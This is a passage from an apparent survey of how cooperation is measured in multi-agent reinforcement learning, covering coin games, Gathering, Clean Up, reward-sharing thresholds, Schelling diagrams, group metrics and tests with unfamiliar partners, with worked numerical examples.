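*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* used Coins to test a different kind of measure, the impressions of human players. The researchers trained some agents with a target angle of 0° and others with 45°. Pairs of 0° agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to avoid mismatches, so their joint score stayed around zero. The 45° agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but learned to avoid coins of their partner's colour. To vary competence separately, the researchers made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its moves with random ones.

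Across three studies, 501 participants played with these agents and rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agents seemed. Participants rated the 45° agents much warmer than the 0° agents, and the steady agents more competent than the clumsy ones. They could therefore infer the direction of the setting from a minute of play, without being told about it.

They may simply have been annoyed at losing points. In the second and third studies, the researchers added 2 to every payoff so that no coin reduced anybody's score. The difference in warmth remained, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the two angles produced such different habits with coins that a player could tell the agents apart just by noticing the colours. The studies did not include an agent like Foerster and colleagues', which leaves coins alone for selfish reasons, so they don't show whether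 people would have recognised its motive.

The ratings predicted whom people wanted to play with better than the points they had earned did. In the third study, participants chose between playing another round with the same agent and playing alone, and those who had found the agent warmer were more likely to stay. In the first two studies, however, people tended to prefer the agent they considered less competent, and they preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one. The researchers had not expected this and did not settle on an explanation. One possibility is that a selfish agent does less damage when half its moves are random.

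### Shared rewards and private colours

Giving both agents the same reward removes any conflict of interest, but an agent may still fail to help because it doesn't know what its partner needs. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a coin game around this problem. Two agents share an 8-by-8 grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each agent has a private colour that the other cannot see, and each has ten moves. At the end, both receive

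$$R=n_1^2+n_2^2-n_3^2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the coins the pair collected in the two private colours and $n_3$ counts those in the remaining colour. Six coins split evenly between the private colours earn $9+9=18$. Six coins spread evenly over all three colours earn only $4+4-4=4$. An agent that knows only its own colour can't tell which of the other two to pick up.

The agents in this study work out the hidden colour by imagining themselves in the partner's place:

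1. Each agent has a neural network that takes in the board, its own colour and a guess at its partner's colour, and returns a probability for each move.
2. After the partner moves, the agent runs the same network from the partner's position, with the guessed colour now standing in as the mover's own.
3. It adjusts the guess, in ten small steps, so that the move the partner actually made becomes more probable. The network itself stays fixed until the end of the game.
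4. It uses the revised guess to choose its next move.

In about three-quarters of games, the agent settled on the correct guess of its partner's colour, usually within the first five steps, and kept to it until the end. Agents that made such guesses collected clearly more coins of the partner's colour than of the useless colour, though fewer than of their own. Agents that did not guess collected about as many of the partner's colour as of the useless one. This was true even of agents that had learned to predict the partner's next move correctly about half the time, so an agent can learn to predict moves this well without learning its partner's goal.

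The method depends on the partner choosing as the agent would in its place. It infers which colour the partner wants but does not test whether the partner is friendly. Raileanu and colleagues also used it in a competitive game in which two agents needed the same scarce ingredients and only one could finish its recipe. Agents that inferred their rival's recipe won about 75–80% of games against agents that did not, so inferring another agent's goal is not evidence of cooperative intent.

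In *ColorGrid* (2025), a leader and a follower move around a 32-by-32 grid filled with blocks of three colours. One colour at a time is the goal. Picking up a block of that colour earns points for both agents, and picking up any other block loses points for both. The goal colour has about a 2% chance of changing at each step. Only the leader knows the current goal, so the follower has to infer it from what the leader picks up.

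The researchers trained followers alongside a skilled leader that had stopped learning, and varied only the reward for a correct block. Each wrong block carried a 1-point penalty.

| Reward for a correct block | Average value of a random block | What the follower learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | $+\tfrac23$ | Collect every block |
| 2 | 0 | Collect the right colour often, with some mistakes |
| 1 | $-\tfrac13$ | Collect nothing |

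All three followers had a fully shared reward, yet an observer might call the first reckless, the second helpful and the third idle. Grabbing everything produced a net gain in the first setting and doing nothing was safe in the last, so neither of those followers learned to watch the leader. All three could have done better, since a simple scripted follower that went after whichever colour the leader had last collected outscored them. The comparison used a single random seed, so the exact boundaries between these behaviours may shift.

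Some of the trouble comes from early learning, when agents pick up blocks almost at random. In a separate test, both agents knew the goal colour, and picking up a random block lost points on average. With the full penalty from the start, their joint score was about −1. When the penalty started at zero and rose gradually, they reached 33, or 49 if they were also trained to predict the goal colour. The gradual penalty changed how many points agents lost for mistakes while learning, but not whose points counted.

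### Goals that only partly overlap

Agents may also share only some goals, so a good partner has to recognise when there is nothing to cooperate on. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) studied this in two grid tasks in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*. In the simpler task, each of the board's four corners is worth either 1 point or nothing to each agent, and agents can collect these points only if both go to the same corner. A centre tile gives 0.2 points to an agent that reaches it alone. The agent sees a slightly noisy signal of its partner's goals.

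If the agent and its partner want the same corners, the agent should head for one of them. If they have no corner in common, the agent should settle for the centre, because waiting for the partner in a corner is futile. The other task works the same way with three kinds of fruit, some of which take two agents to collect.

The researchers distinguish between pursuing goals that earn the agent nothing, pursuing joint goals that the partner doesn't share, and passing up joint goals that the partner does share. They compare how often an agent pursues joint goals when its goals fully overlap with its partner's and when they don't overlap at all. An agent that always goes to a corner would look very cooperative when the goals fully overlap, but the difference between its two rates would be zero because its choice doesn't depend on its partner.

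Standard reinforcement learning did badly at this, choosing the correct tile less than 30% of the time in the corner task when the goals did not overlap. The researchers' own method, GRILL, first imitates other agents to learn how to reach goals, then uses reward to learn which goal to choose. In the fruit task, GRILL chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time and earned more than the other methods, whether or not the goals overlapped. But when the partner shared the joint goals, GRILL passed them up somewhat more often than the other methods did.

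Adding a component that learned to predict the partner's actions raised average returns in the fruit task by only 5.5% when the signal of the partner's goals was clear, but by 95% when the signal was very noisy and by 143% when there was no signal. As in the hidden-colour game, watching the partner helps most when there is no easier way to learn its goals.

All of this measures success by the agent's own reward. Suppose an agent walks to a corner worth a point to its partner and nothing to itself. Taylor-Davies and colleagues count that as a mistake, which is correct if $\lambda=0$. But if $\lambda=0.5$, the partner's point is worth 0.5 to the agent, more than the centre tile offers. Without knowing $\lambda$, an observer cannot tell from this move whether the agent has failed to learn or is doing its partner a favour.

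### How much reward must agents exchange?

Instead of choosing a weight and seeing what happens, one can ask how large it must be before cooperation becomes each agent's best choice. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, have each of $n$ agents keep a share $s$ of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

$$R_i'=s\,R_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

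Agents are selfish when $s=1$, and all $n$ agents receive the same team reward when $s=1/n$. The self-interest level $s^*$ is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate, so a low $s^*$ means that they have strong reasons not to cooperate in that game.

Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$ and $T=4$ each keep a share $s$ of their reward and give the rest to the other. Against a cooperator, cooperating then yields 3 and defecting yields $4s$. Against a defector, cooperating yields $4(1-s)$ and defecting yields 1. Cooperation is better in both cases when $s<\tfrac34$, so each player must give away more than a quarter of its reward. The earlier weight is $\lambda=(1-s)/s$, so the threshold is $\lambda=\tfrac13$, the same as in Coins when the partner will collect whatever the agent leaves.

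For larger games, nobody can write down the payoffs of every policy, so Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training. They start with one agent and add others gradually, so the agents can learn the basics before they have to interact with many others. Once all the agents are present and have trained on their own rewards alone, the researchers lower $s$ step by step and continue training. They take $s^*$ to be the largest share at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best they observed. Starting from selfish policies makes this a demanding test, because the exchange has to be strong enough to change behavior the agents have already learned.

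They applied the method to seven-player versions of the apple-patch and river games:

| Game | Estimated self-interest level | Team reward would require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commons Harvest (apple patches) | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Clean Up (polluted river) | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.14 |

Cooperation did not require agents to value one another's rewards as much as their own. Agents had to give away around 70% of their reward in Commons Harvest and 75% in Clean Up, but that reward was split among six others. An agent's own apple therefore still counted two and a half times as much as an apple eaten by any one of the others in Commons Harvest ($s=0.29$), and twice as much in Clean Up ($s=0.25$).

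The estimate for Commons Harvest is firmer than the one for Clean Up. In Commons Harvest, the group's total rose from 295 to 540 when the share fell from 0.33 to 0.29. In Clean Up, it rose only from 4,173 to 4,613 when the share fell from 0.29 to 0.25, with five training runs at each value, and the difference would not have passed a stricter statistical test. The level also depends on the agents' earlier training. Agents that had learned the games alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others to overcome, learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than $s^*$.

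A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma by the researchers' definition. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones reward everybody. Eating a mushroom also makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new growth. This made green the better choice even for a selfish agent. Agents trained with the full group from the beginning did not discover this and ate red mushrooms almost exclusively, which seemed greedy but earned them fewer points.

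In Clean Up, reward exchange produced the opposite appearance. Before the exchange, three agents would clean the river until apples appeared and then leave to harvest them. Afterwards, one of the three cleaned full time and ate no apples. Someone who saw only the board would think this agent was altruistic, but it received a share of the reward for every apple the others ate. The formula doesn't determine whether to call that share a wage or a concern for the others, since $R_i'$ is the same either way.

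## Scarcity and attack: labelling learned policies by what they do

If every agent trains only on its own points, they all give zero weight to their partner's points, so that weight can't explain why some play more aggressively than others. Leibo and colleagues studied this case in 2017 by training pairs of selfish agents in two grid games. They varied the surroundings and labelled the resulting policies cooperative or defecting based on the agents' behaviour. They introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for a Markov game in which policies labelled this way have payoffs that satisfy the social dilemma inequalities.

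### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a shared board. Each apple earns 1 point, and a new one grows in its place after a fixed number of steps. A player can move in four directions, turn, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. A player hit twice by the beam leaves the board for a fixed time. Hits themselves don't change either player's score, so the only reason to attack is to have the apples to oneself while the rival is gone.

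In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Some wolves learned to find each other first and then chase the prey together, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner.

The agents were Q-learners that used a neural network instead of a table to store their estimates. Each saw only the part of the board around it and treated its partner as part of the environment.

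Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back in Gathering and how long a player stayed off the board after being hit. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or removals were long. The differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further learning changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

An example with invented numbers shows why both settings matter. Suppose a player can collect at most one apple every two steps, and needs 20 steps to chase and hit its rival, collecting none in that time.

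- If the board produces 0.4 apples per step, each player gets 0.2, so the attack costs 4 apples. With the rival gone, the attacker collects 0.4 per step instead of 0.2. A 50-step removal therefore gains it 10 apples, but a 10-step removal gains only 2.
- If the board produces 1 apple per step, each player is already collecting as fast as it can. Removing the rival gains nothing, however long it stays away.

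An agent that attacks on the first board and not on the second may have exactly the same motive on both.

A different kind of training has produced a similar pattern. *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) describes a game called Survivor, in which agents need food and lose a little reward for killing each other. A population of 225 agents gathered food and left each other alone. When there were 630, those near the food rushed for it, while those further away started killing other agents. Scarcity is the obvious explanation, although crowding may also have put more targets within reach.

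Researchers still use beams that don't directly add or remove points for anyone. For example, in one game from *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a hit sends the target back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps.

### From counting shots to a payoff matrix

To find out whether Gathering is a social dilemma, one first has to decide which policies count as cooperating. Leibo and colleagues define the procedure as follows:

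1. Choose a social behaviour metric, a number computed from what a policy does. For Gathering, they counted how often a player fired and divided by the time both players were on the board. For Wolfpack, they used 2 minus the average number of wolves at a capture, which is 1 for wolves that always hunt alone and 0 for wolves that always hunt together.
2. Set two thresholds. Policies below the lower one are cooperative and policies above the upper one are defecting. Those in between get no label, because cooperativeness is a matter of degree.
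3. Draw a cooperative and a defecting policy for each player, and have them play each other in all four combinations.
4. Repeat with new draws until the average rewards settle. These averages are the empirical payoff matrix, which supplies $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$.
5. Check whether the four payoffs satisfy the inequalities.

Here are five invented policies, with thresholds of 2 and 8 shots per 100 steps.

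| Policy | Shots per 100 steps | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | 0.5 | Cooperative |
| W | 1.5 | Cooperative |
| X | 4 | None |
| Y | 9 | Defecting |
| Z | 12 | Defecting |

Suppose two cooperators playing together average 50 apples each, and two defectors average 30 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 15 and the defector 65. Then $R=50$, $P=30$, $S=15$ and $T=65$. Mutual cooperation yields more than either mutual defection or being exploited, and $2R=100$ exceeds $T+S=80$. Both incentives to defect are present, greed because $65>50$ and fear because $30>15$, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

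Now suppose that Z fires constantly but always misses. It wastes some time, so it collects 45 apples against a cooperator, who still gets 50. Two copies of Z get 45 each. Y is as dangerous as before and takes 65 against Z, leaving it 15. Averaging over Y and Z gives

$$T=\frac{65+45}{2}=55,\qquad S=\frac{15+50}{2}=32.5,\qquad P=\frac{30+65+15+45}{4}=38.75.$$

With $R$ still at 50, this is again a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though one of the two "defectors" has never hit anyone. If Y also missed every shot, $T$ and $P$ would both be 45 and $S$ would be 50, so there would be neither greed nor fear. Checking the inequalities can therefore reveal a label that is wrong about every policy, but may not reveal one that is wrong about half of them.

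In practice, Leibo and colleagues sorted the policies by where they had trained, treating those from boards with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators and those from boards with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. The researchers then had these policies play each other at each combination of apple supply and removal length. Most combinations that satisfied the inequalities were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take everything. Fear arose because two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken.

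Sorting policies by their training makes $S$ harder to interpret. The cooperators learned in settings that gave them little reason to shoot and little need to dodge, and then had to play where both mattered. If such an agent does badly against an aggressor, the cause may be its restraint, or it may never have learned to dodge.

A two-by-two matrix also leaves out every policy that fits neither label. For example, a player that fires only after being hit might do better than either a peaceful or an aggressive player, so mutual aggression may be an equilibrium of the matrix but not of the full game.

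### When a larger network looks more hostile

Leibo and colleagues also kept the games the same and changed the agents.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give later rewards more weight | More | More |
| Train on a larger store of past experience | Less | Less |
| Use a larger neural network | More | Less |

Larger networks increased defection in Gathering but cooperation in Wolfpack, so they did not make agents more competitive in general. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to what agents have to learn. In Gathering, a peaceful player can concentrate on the apples and almost ignore its rival, but an attacker has to line up with a moving target and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter need only follow the prey, while wolves that hunt together have to adjust to each other. In both games, the larger network made it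 easier to learn the behaviour that required more coordination, whether that behaviour was labelled defection or cooperation.

A label based on behaviour can therefore measure skill when the observer thinks it measures motive. This mistake is especially easy to make in reinforcement learning, because an agent has to learn how to carry out a strategy while it is still learning whether the strategy is rewarding. In a matrix game, by contrast, defecting takes no more skill than cooperating.

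On the nine-square strip, an agent that expected many more rounds had better reason to cooperate, because its favours could be returned later. In Gathering, patience can encourage attack instead, because an agent has to spend time aiming before it can enjoy the apples alone. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

A larger store of experience gives an agent more examples of how its partner behaves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering this helps agents evade the beam more than it helps them aim, and that in Wolfpack it gives them more chances to learn to hunt together. Neither explanation requires a change in how much an agent cares about its partner.

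Automating part of an agent's job is one way to separate skill from willingness. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) does this with language-model agents that can help each other without losing anything themselves. It automates requests for help and responses to them separately, to see which part is failing. Some models had trouble carrying out the task, and an explicit protocol doubled their performance. Others understood the objective but withheld information, and began to cooperate when they received a 10% share of the benefit.

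The equivalent in Gathering would be a beam that aims automatically. If, with this beam, small networks attacked as often as large ones, they were probably peaceful before because they lacked skill.

### What firing the beam says about intention

Leibo and colleagues' metric counts every shot, whether or not it hits anything. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) shows how misleading such a count can be. Two agents with short-range weapons moved around a simulated room rather than a grid. In one version, they earned a reward for every step they stayed alive, and the episode ended when only one was left. The trained agents constantly attacked empty air but almost stopped attacking when an opponent came within reach.

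Counting attacks would rank these agents among the most hostile in the study, even though they were avoiding harm. They also had a selfish reason to avoid it, because killing the opponent would end the episode and stop the survivor from collecting more reward. In another version, where Fanti saw no clear incentive to compete, agents almost always attacked an opponent within reach but did not seek one out. Fanti's descriptions come from watching the agents play, so they don't measure how strong the pattern was.

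An agent's total number of shots would be less informative than a comparison of how often it fires with a rival in its line of fire and with nobody there. This comparison would separate Fanti's pacifists from agents that shoot at each other. Recording hits and misses separately would also help, since a low hit rate may reflect poor aim.

Even well-aimed shots may be defensive. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a test in which one aggressive newcomer joins eight agents that have been dividing up territory. A group that divides territory fairly and can still defend itself should do much better than an equally fair group that has forgotten how. Counting shots would make the first group look less cooperative, although both groups treat their own members equally well. Recording who fired first helps, but an agent that has learned to expect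 an attack may shoot first to protect itself.

Sometimes the game's rules cause the shooting. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) used a version of Gathering in which two players could remove each other on the same step. Agents ended up repeatedly knocking each other out, so neither collected anything, and the researchers changed the rule.

Peacefulness is ambiguous too. An agent may leave its rival alone because it cannot aim, because it has not discovered what an attack is worth, or because an attack is worth nothing. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, watched agents move from peace to conflict without any change in their reward. In their game, twelve players collect apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and not at all once an area is bare.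 Training went through three phases:

- At first, agents found no benefit in the beam and quickly stopped using it, while apples remained plentiful.
- They then became so good at collecting that they stripped the board, and ended up with less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
- Finally, they discovered that removing a rival left more of the scarce apples for themselves. They began to attack even when apples were less scarce, and the group's total recovered to slightly above its original level.

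The total recovered because agents that are off the board cannot eat, which gives apples time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the supply. When only one agent had a beam, it kept the others out of a small territory, harvested there without exhausting the apples, and earned more than the rest. The attackers were conserving apples, but nothing in their training rewarded them for doing so for the group.

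A game with more than two players does not fit in a simple two-by-two matrix, so Perolat and colleagues plotted the average returns of players with and without the beam against the number of players without it. Late in training, having the beam gave a player a higher return regardless of how many others had it, so in equilibrium everyone would be an attacker. But the group's return was highest when seven players could not attack and the rest could. Calling every attacker a defector would therefore mean that the group did best with several defectors in it.

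Lack of skill is a less likely explanation for peace in Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), because Gallego supplied ready-made functions for finding paths and aiming the beam. Language models used these to write policies for a ten-player Gathering game as computer programs. One program never fires. It assigns each square to the player who can reach it soonest, and each player collects in its own territory. Another also divides the board, but chases wounded rivals up to eight squares away and flees when one more hit would remove it.

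Both programs had access to the same aiming tools. The language model that wrote the peaceful program had seen measures of how the group was faring, while the model that wrote the aggressive program had seen only the average reward. The models' task was to raise the average reward per player, and all ten players ran the same program, so shooting a rival could not give one program an advantage over another. Gallego found that the fighting wasted moves, so the aggressive program is better described as a poor solution than as a competitive one.

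### Richer games with the same dilemma

Agents may behave very differently in two games with the same kind of payoff matrix. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, trained an agent called Shaper to influence how its partner learns, and tested it on two grid games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Coins, Shaper averaged 4.6 points per episode while its partner lost 3.4. In a larger game with longer sequences of moves, Shaper averaged 22.4 and its partner 21.5, whereas ordinary learners earned between about 5.6 and 7.

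An observer would call Shaper an exploiter in the first game and an excellent partner in the second, though its objective was its own return in both. Khan and colleagues conclude that Coins is inadequate for studying cooperation that unfolds over many moves, because simple strategies are enough to steer a partner in that game.

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, kept the rewards the same and changed only how predictable the board was. Two agents share a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. If they reach the stag together, each earns 25. An agent loses 1 for reaching the stag alone and earns 2 for reaching a plant. Each agent stops after its first reward, so an episode resembles a single choice between hunting and foraging.

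The researchers made eight versions, varying whether the agents started in fixed or random positions, whether the stag did, and whether the stag approached the nearest agent or wandered. In five versions, agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, they foraged almost exclusively, even with up to twelve times as much training. The stag wandered in all three, but it also wandered in one of the five successful versions, so its movement doesn't fully explain the difference.

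To find out whether agents could learn to hunt in the three difficult versions, Yasir and colleagues first trained them with plants worth nothing and a small penalty for every step. They then restored the original rewards, and the agents continued to hunt. They now had both hunting and foraging policies for each version, and used them to fill in empirical payoff matrices by Leibo and colleagues' method. The table gives the first player's payoffs. The last column, calculated from them, shows how likely the partner must be to hunt for hunting to be the better choice.

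| What is random | Both hunt ($R$) | Hunt alone ($S$) | Forage alone ($T$) | Both forage ($P$) | Partner must hunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag's movement | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 10% of the time |
| Stag's movement, agents' start | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 14% of the time |
| All three | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 19% of the time |

All three matrices are Stag Hunts, with no greed and a little fear. In each, mutual hunting and mutual foraging are both equilibria, as in the simple matrix game. Changing the board affected which equilibrium the agents learned to reach.

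Hunting is the risk-dominant choice in all three versions under the usual definition, because it does better against a partner equally likely to hunt or forage. Yasir and colleagues instead apply the term to foraging. Only extreme distrust of a trained partner would therefore justify foraging. More likely, the agents foraged because untrained agents rarely reached a wandering stag together, so they learned to take the plants before they could learn to hunt. Even in the table's last version, the average reward of the policies labelled cooperative implies that they caught the stag together in only about a third of episodes.

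Attitude to risk can also change what an agent does without changing the game or how it values its partner. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, model agents as risk-averse, which discourages policies that do well on average but occasionally turn out very badly. One of the risk measures they describe values an uncertain reward $X$ at

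$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\tau X}\right],$$

where a higher $\tau$ gives bad outcomes more weight. Take Yasir and colleagues' original rewards and suppose the partner hunts half the time. Hunting then brings 25 or −1, an average of 12, against a certain 2 from foraging. With $\tau=0.1$, the gamble is worth about 5.2 and the agent should hunt. With $\tau=0.5$, it is worth only about 0.4 and the agent should forage. Both agents want only their own points, but sorting policies by whether they hunt would label the first a cooperator and the second a defector.

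## Group measures and tests with unfamiliar partners

Labelling each policy by how often it fires would not have revealed that fighting raised the total harvest in the twelve-player apple game. To see effects like that, Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures of how a whole group fares. Take $N$ agents playing for $T$ steps. Let $R^i$ be the total reward of agent $i$, $t^i$ the average step at which it collects a reward, and $O$ the number of steps that agents spend off the board after being hit, added up over all of them. For one episode,

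$$U=\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T},\qquad E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i},\qquad S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i,\qquad P=\frac{NT-O}{T}.$$

- **Efficiency** ($U$) is the group's reward per step.
- **Equality** ($E$) is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. It is 1 when all agents earn the same and $1/N$ when one agent earns everything.
- **Sustainability** ($S$) is the average time at which rewards come in. A steady harvest gives about half the length of the episode, and stripping the board early gives less.
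- **Peace** ($P$) is the average number of agents on the board.

Here is an invented record of two pairs, each playing for ten steps.

| | Steps at which A eats an apple | Steps at which B eats an apple | Time off the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pair | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | None |
| Second pair | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 | B, steps 3 to 7 |

Both pairs eat eight apples, so $U=0.8$ for each. The first pair has $E=1$, $S=(5+6)/2=5.5$ and $P=2$. For the second,

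$$E=1-\frac{4+4}{2\cdot 2\cdot 8}=0.75,\qquad S=\frac{3.5+1.5}{2}=2.5,\qquad P=\frac{20-5}{10}=1.5.$$

The other three measures reflect a large difference in conduct that the total does not. They still don't show that A was the aggressor, since A may have been firing back after B shot and missed. Peace depends only on how long agents are off the board, so it stays at its maximum during a fight in which every shot misses.

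A low equality score can result from the layout of the map rather than from some agents being greedier than others. Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents with the same abilities on maps divided into regions. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time. Learning first brought no such advantage when the regions had several entrances or no walls.

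The equality formula can also give meaningless values when agents can lose points. For example, returns of 3 and −2 give $E=-1.5$. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* counts negative returns as zero, which changes the score in this example to 0.5.

### What one more cooperator earns

Group measures describe results, but they don't show what any one player would have gained by acting differently. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses Schelling diagrams, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, to examine this in five-player versions of the river and apple games. Each diagram plots two curves against the number $\ell$ of *other* players who cooperate. $R_c(\ell+1)$ is what a player earns by cooperating too, and $R_d(\ell)$ is what it earns by defecting.

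With two players, the diagram contains the four payoffs of a social dilemma: $R_c(2)=R$, $R_c(1)=S$, $R_d(1)=T$ and $R_d(0)=P$. The defection curve is above the cooperation curve on the right, where most others cooperate, if there is greed, and on the left, where few do, if there is fear.

Suppose five players share a river, and apples grow only if at least three of them clean it. The payoffs are invented.

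| Others who clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player cleans | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Player only harvests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 20 |

This game involves greed but not fear. If exactly two others are cleaning, a selfish player should clean too, because otherwise nobody eats. Three cleaners and two harvesters are therefore in equilibrium, even though the cleaners earn 6 each and the harvesters 14, so cleaning in that group is no evidence of generosity. Cleaning when three others are already doing so is better evidence, because the player gives up 4 points.

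For the real games, Hughes and colleagues had to train cooperators and defectors, which they did by changing the rules. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they made some agents unable to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. The resulting diagrams confirm that both games are social dilemmas, but they don't explain why an agent would show restraint, since the rules forced the cooperators in Harvest to do so.

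A Schelling diagram also depends on how far the agents have been trained. In Perolat and colleagues' plot of returns with and without the beam, after 500 episodes of training, replacing one beam user with a peaceful agent lowered everyone else's return. After 3,000 episodes, when more than five peaceful agents were present, the same replacement raised the remaining beam users' returns and lowered the other peaceful agents' returns.

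Hughes and colleagues then trained agents that lost reward whenever others were doing better than they were, a simple model of envy. Players could fine each other, which took 1 point from the player imposing the fine and 50 from the player fined. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined those who took too much. The other four had no concern for the group built into their rewards and held back because overharvesting led to fines. But the group lost a great deal of reward to fines, so it looks much more successful by apples eaten than by total reward.

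### A separate count for each game

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer nine grid games, each with a measure of cooperative behaviour. They trained agents with the same learning method on individual reward and on common reward, the group's total. The table shows seven of the games and omits two variants of Commons Harvest with similar results.

| Game | What is counted | Count, individual reward | Count, common reward | Return, individual reward | Return, common reward |
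| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | Coins of the collector's own colour | 101 | 164 | 39 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Apples left on the board | 0.9 | 23.7 | 67 | 420 |
| Clean Up | River squares cleaned | 9.3 | 109.5 | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | Gold mined (needs two to four miners) | 298 | 522 | 446 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms eaten (these reward everyone but the eater) | 4.1 | 19.6 | 232 | 398 |
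| Gift Refinement | Tokens received (a gift triples their number) | 0.03 | 28.4 | 105 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | "Cooperate" tokens collected | 58.7 | 73.7 | 144 | 227 |

Common reward raised every count and every return, so the counts respond to a known change in whose points each agent is rewarded for. They are less reliable for other comparisons between agents.

In Coins, the count of matching coins leaves out the harm that selfish agents do to each other. Their count is more than 60% of the cooperators', which makes them look fairly considerate, but each coin of the partner's colour lowers the pair's total by 1, so a return of 39 from 101 matching coins implies that they also took about 62 of each other's.

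In Commons Harvest, an agent can raise the number of apples left by not eating. On the open board, agents whose target social value orientation was fully altruistic left more apples than agents under common reward (37.7 versus 23.7) but had a lower return (255 versus 420). Guo and colleagues warn that such agents may in extreme cases pick no apples.

In Clean Up, agents can do about the same amount of cooperative work and earn very different returns. When agents valued each other's points half as much as their own, they cleaned 107 squares, about as many as under common reward, but their return was 1,780, compared with 970 under common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions led to reward.

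They also drew Schelling diagrams, using agents trained on a common reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual reward as defectors. In Clean Up, they found greed, and apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned. In Coins, they found fear, but an agent whose partner cooperated did better by cooperating too. This is odd, because a cooperator should earn more if it also picks up its partner's coins whenever it passes one. Most likely, the agents trained on individual reward were worse at collecting coins, in which case the diagram partly measures skill.

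### Partners never met in training

Agents that train together can become so used to one another that their good results depend on having those particular partners. Melting Pot tests for this by introducing strangers:

1. Researchers train a population of agents in a game, with as much practice as they like.
2. They separately train another set of agents, called the background population, which the first population never meets during training.
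3. They put members of both populations in the same game and allow no further training. The tested agents may be in the majority ("resident mode") or the minority ("visitor mode").
4. The score is the average return of the tested agents alone.

The unfamiliar partners can have specific habits, such as one kind in Clean Up that cleans only when others are cleaning. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

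An invented example shows why practice partners can mislead. Three policies play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$ and $T=4$. The "clique" policy cooperates only with partners that spin in place before the first round, as its copies do, and defects against everyone else.

| Policy | With a copy of itself | With a stranger that always cooperates | With a stranger that always defects | With a stranger that cooperates until its partner defects, then always defects |
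| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move | 30 | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Clique | 30 | 40 | 10 | 13 |

All three policies cooperate in every round and earn 30 when they play with copies of themselves. The clique policy earns 40 when it plays with a trusting stranger, who earns nothing.

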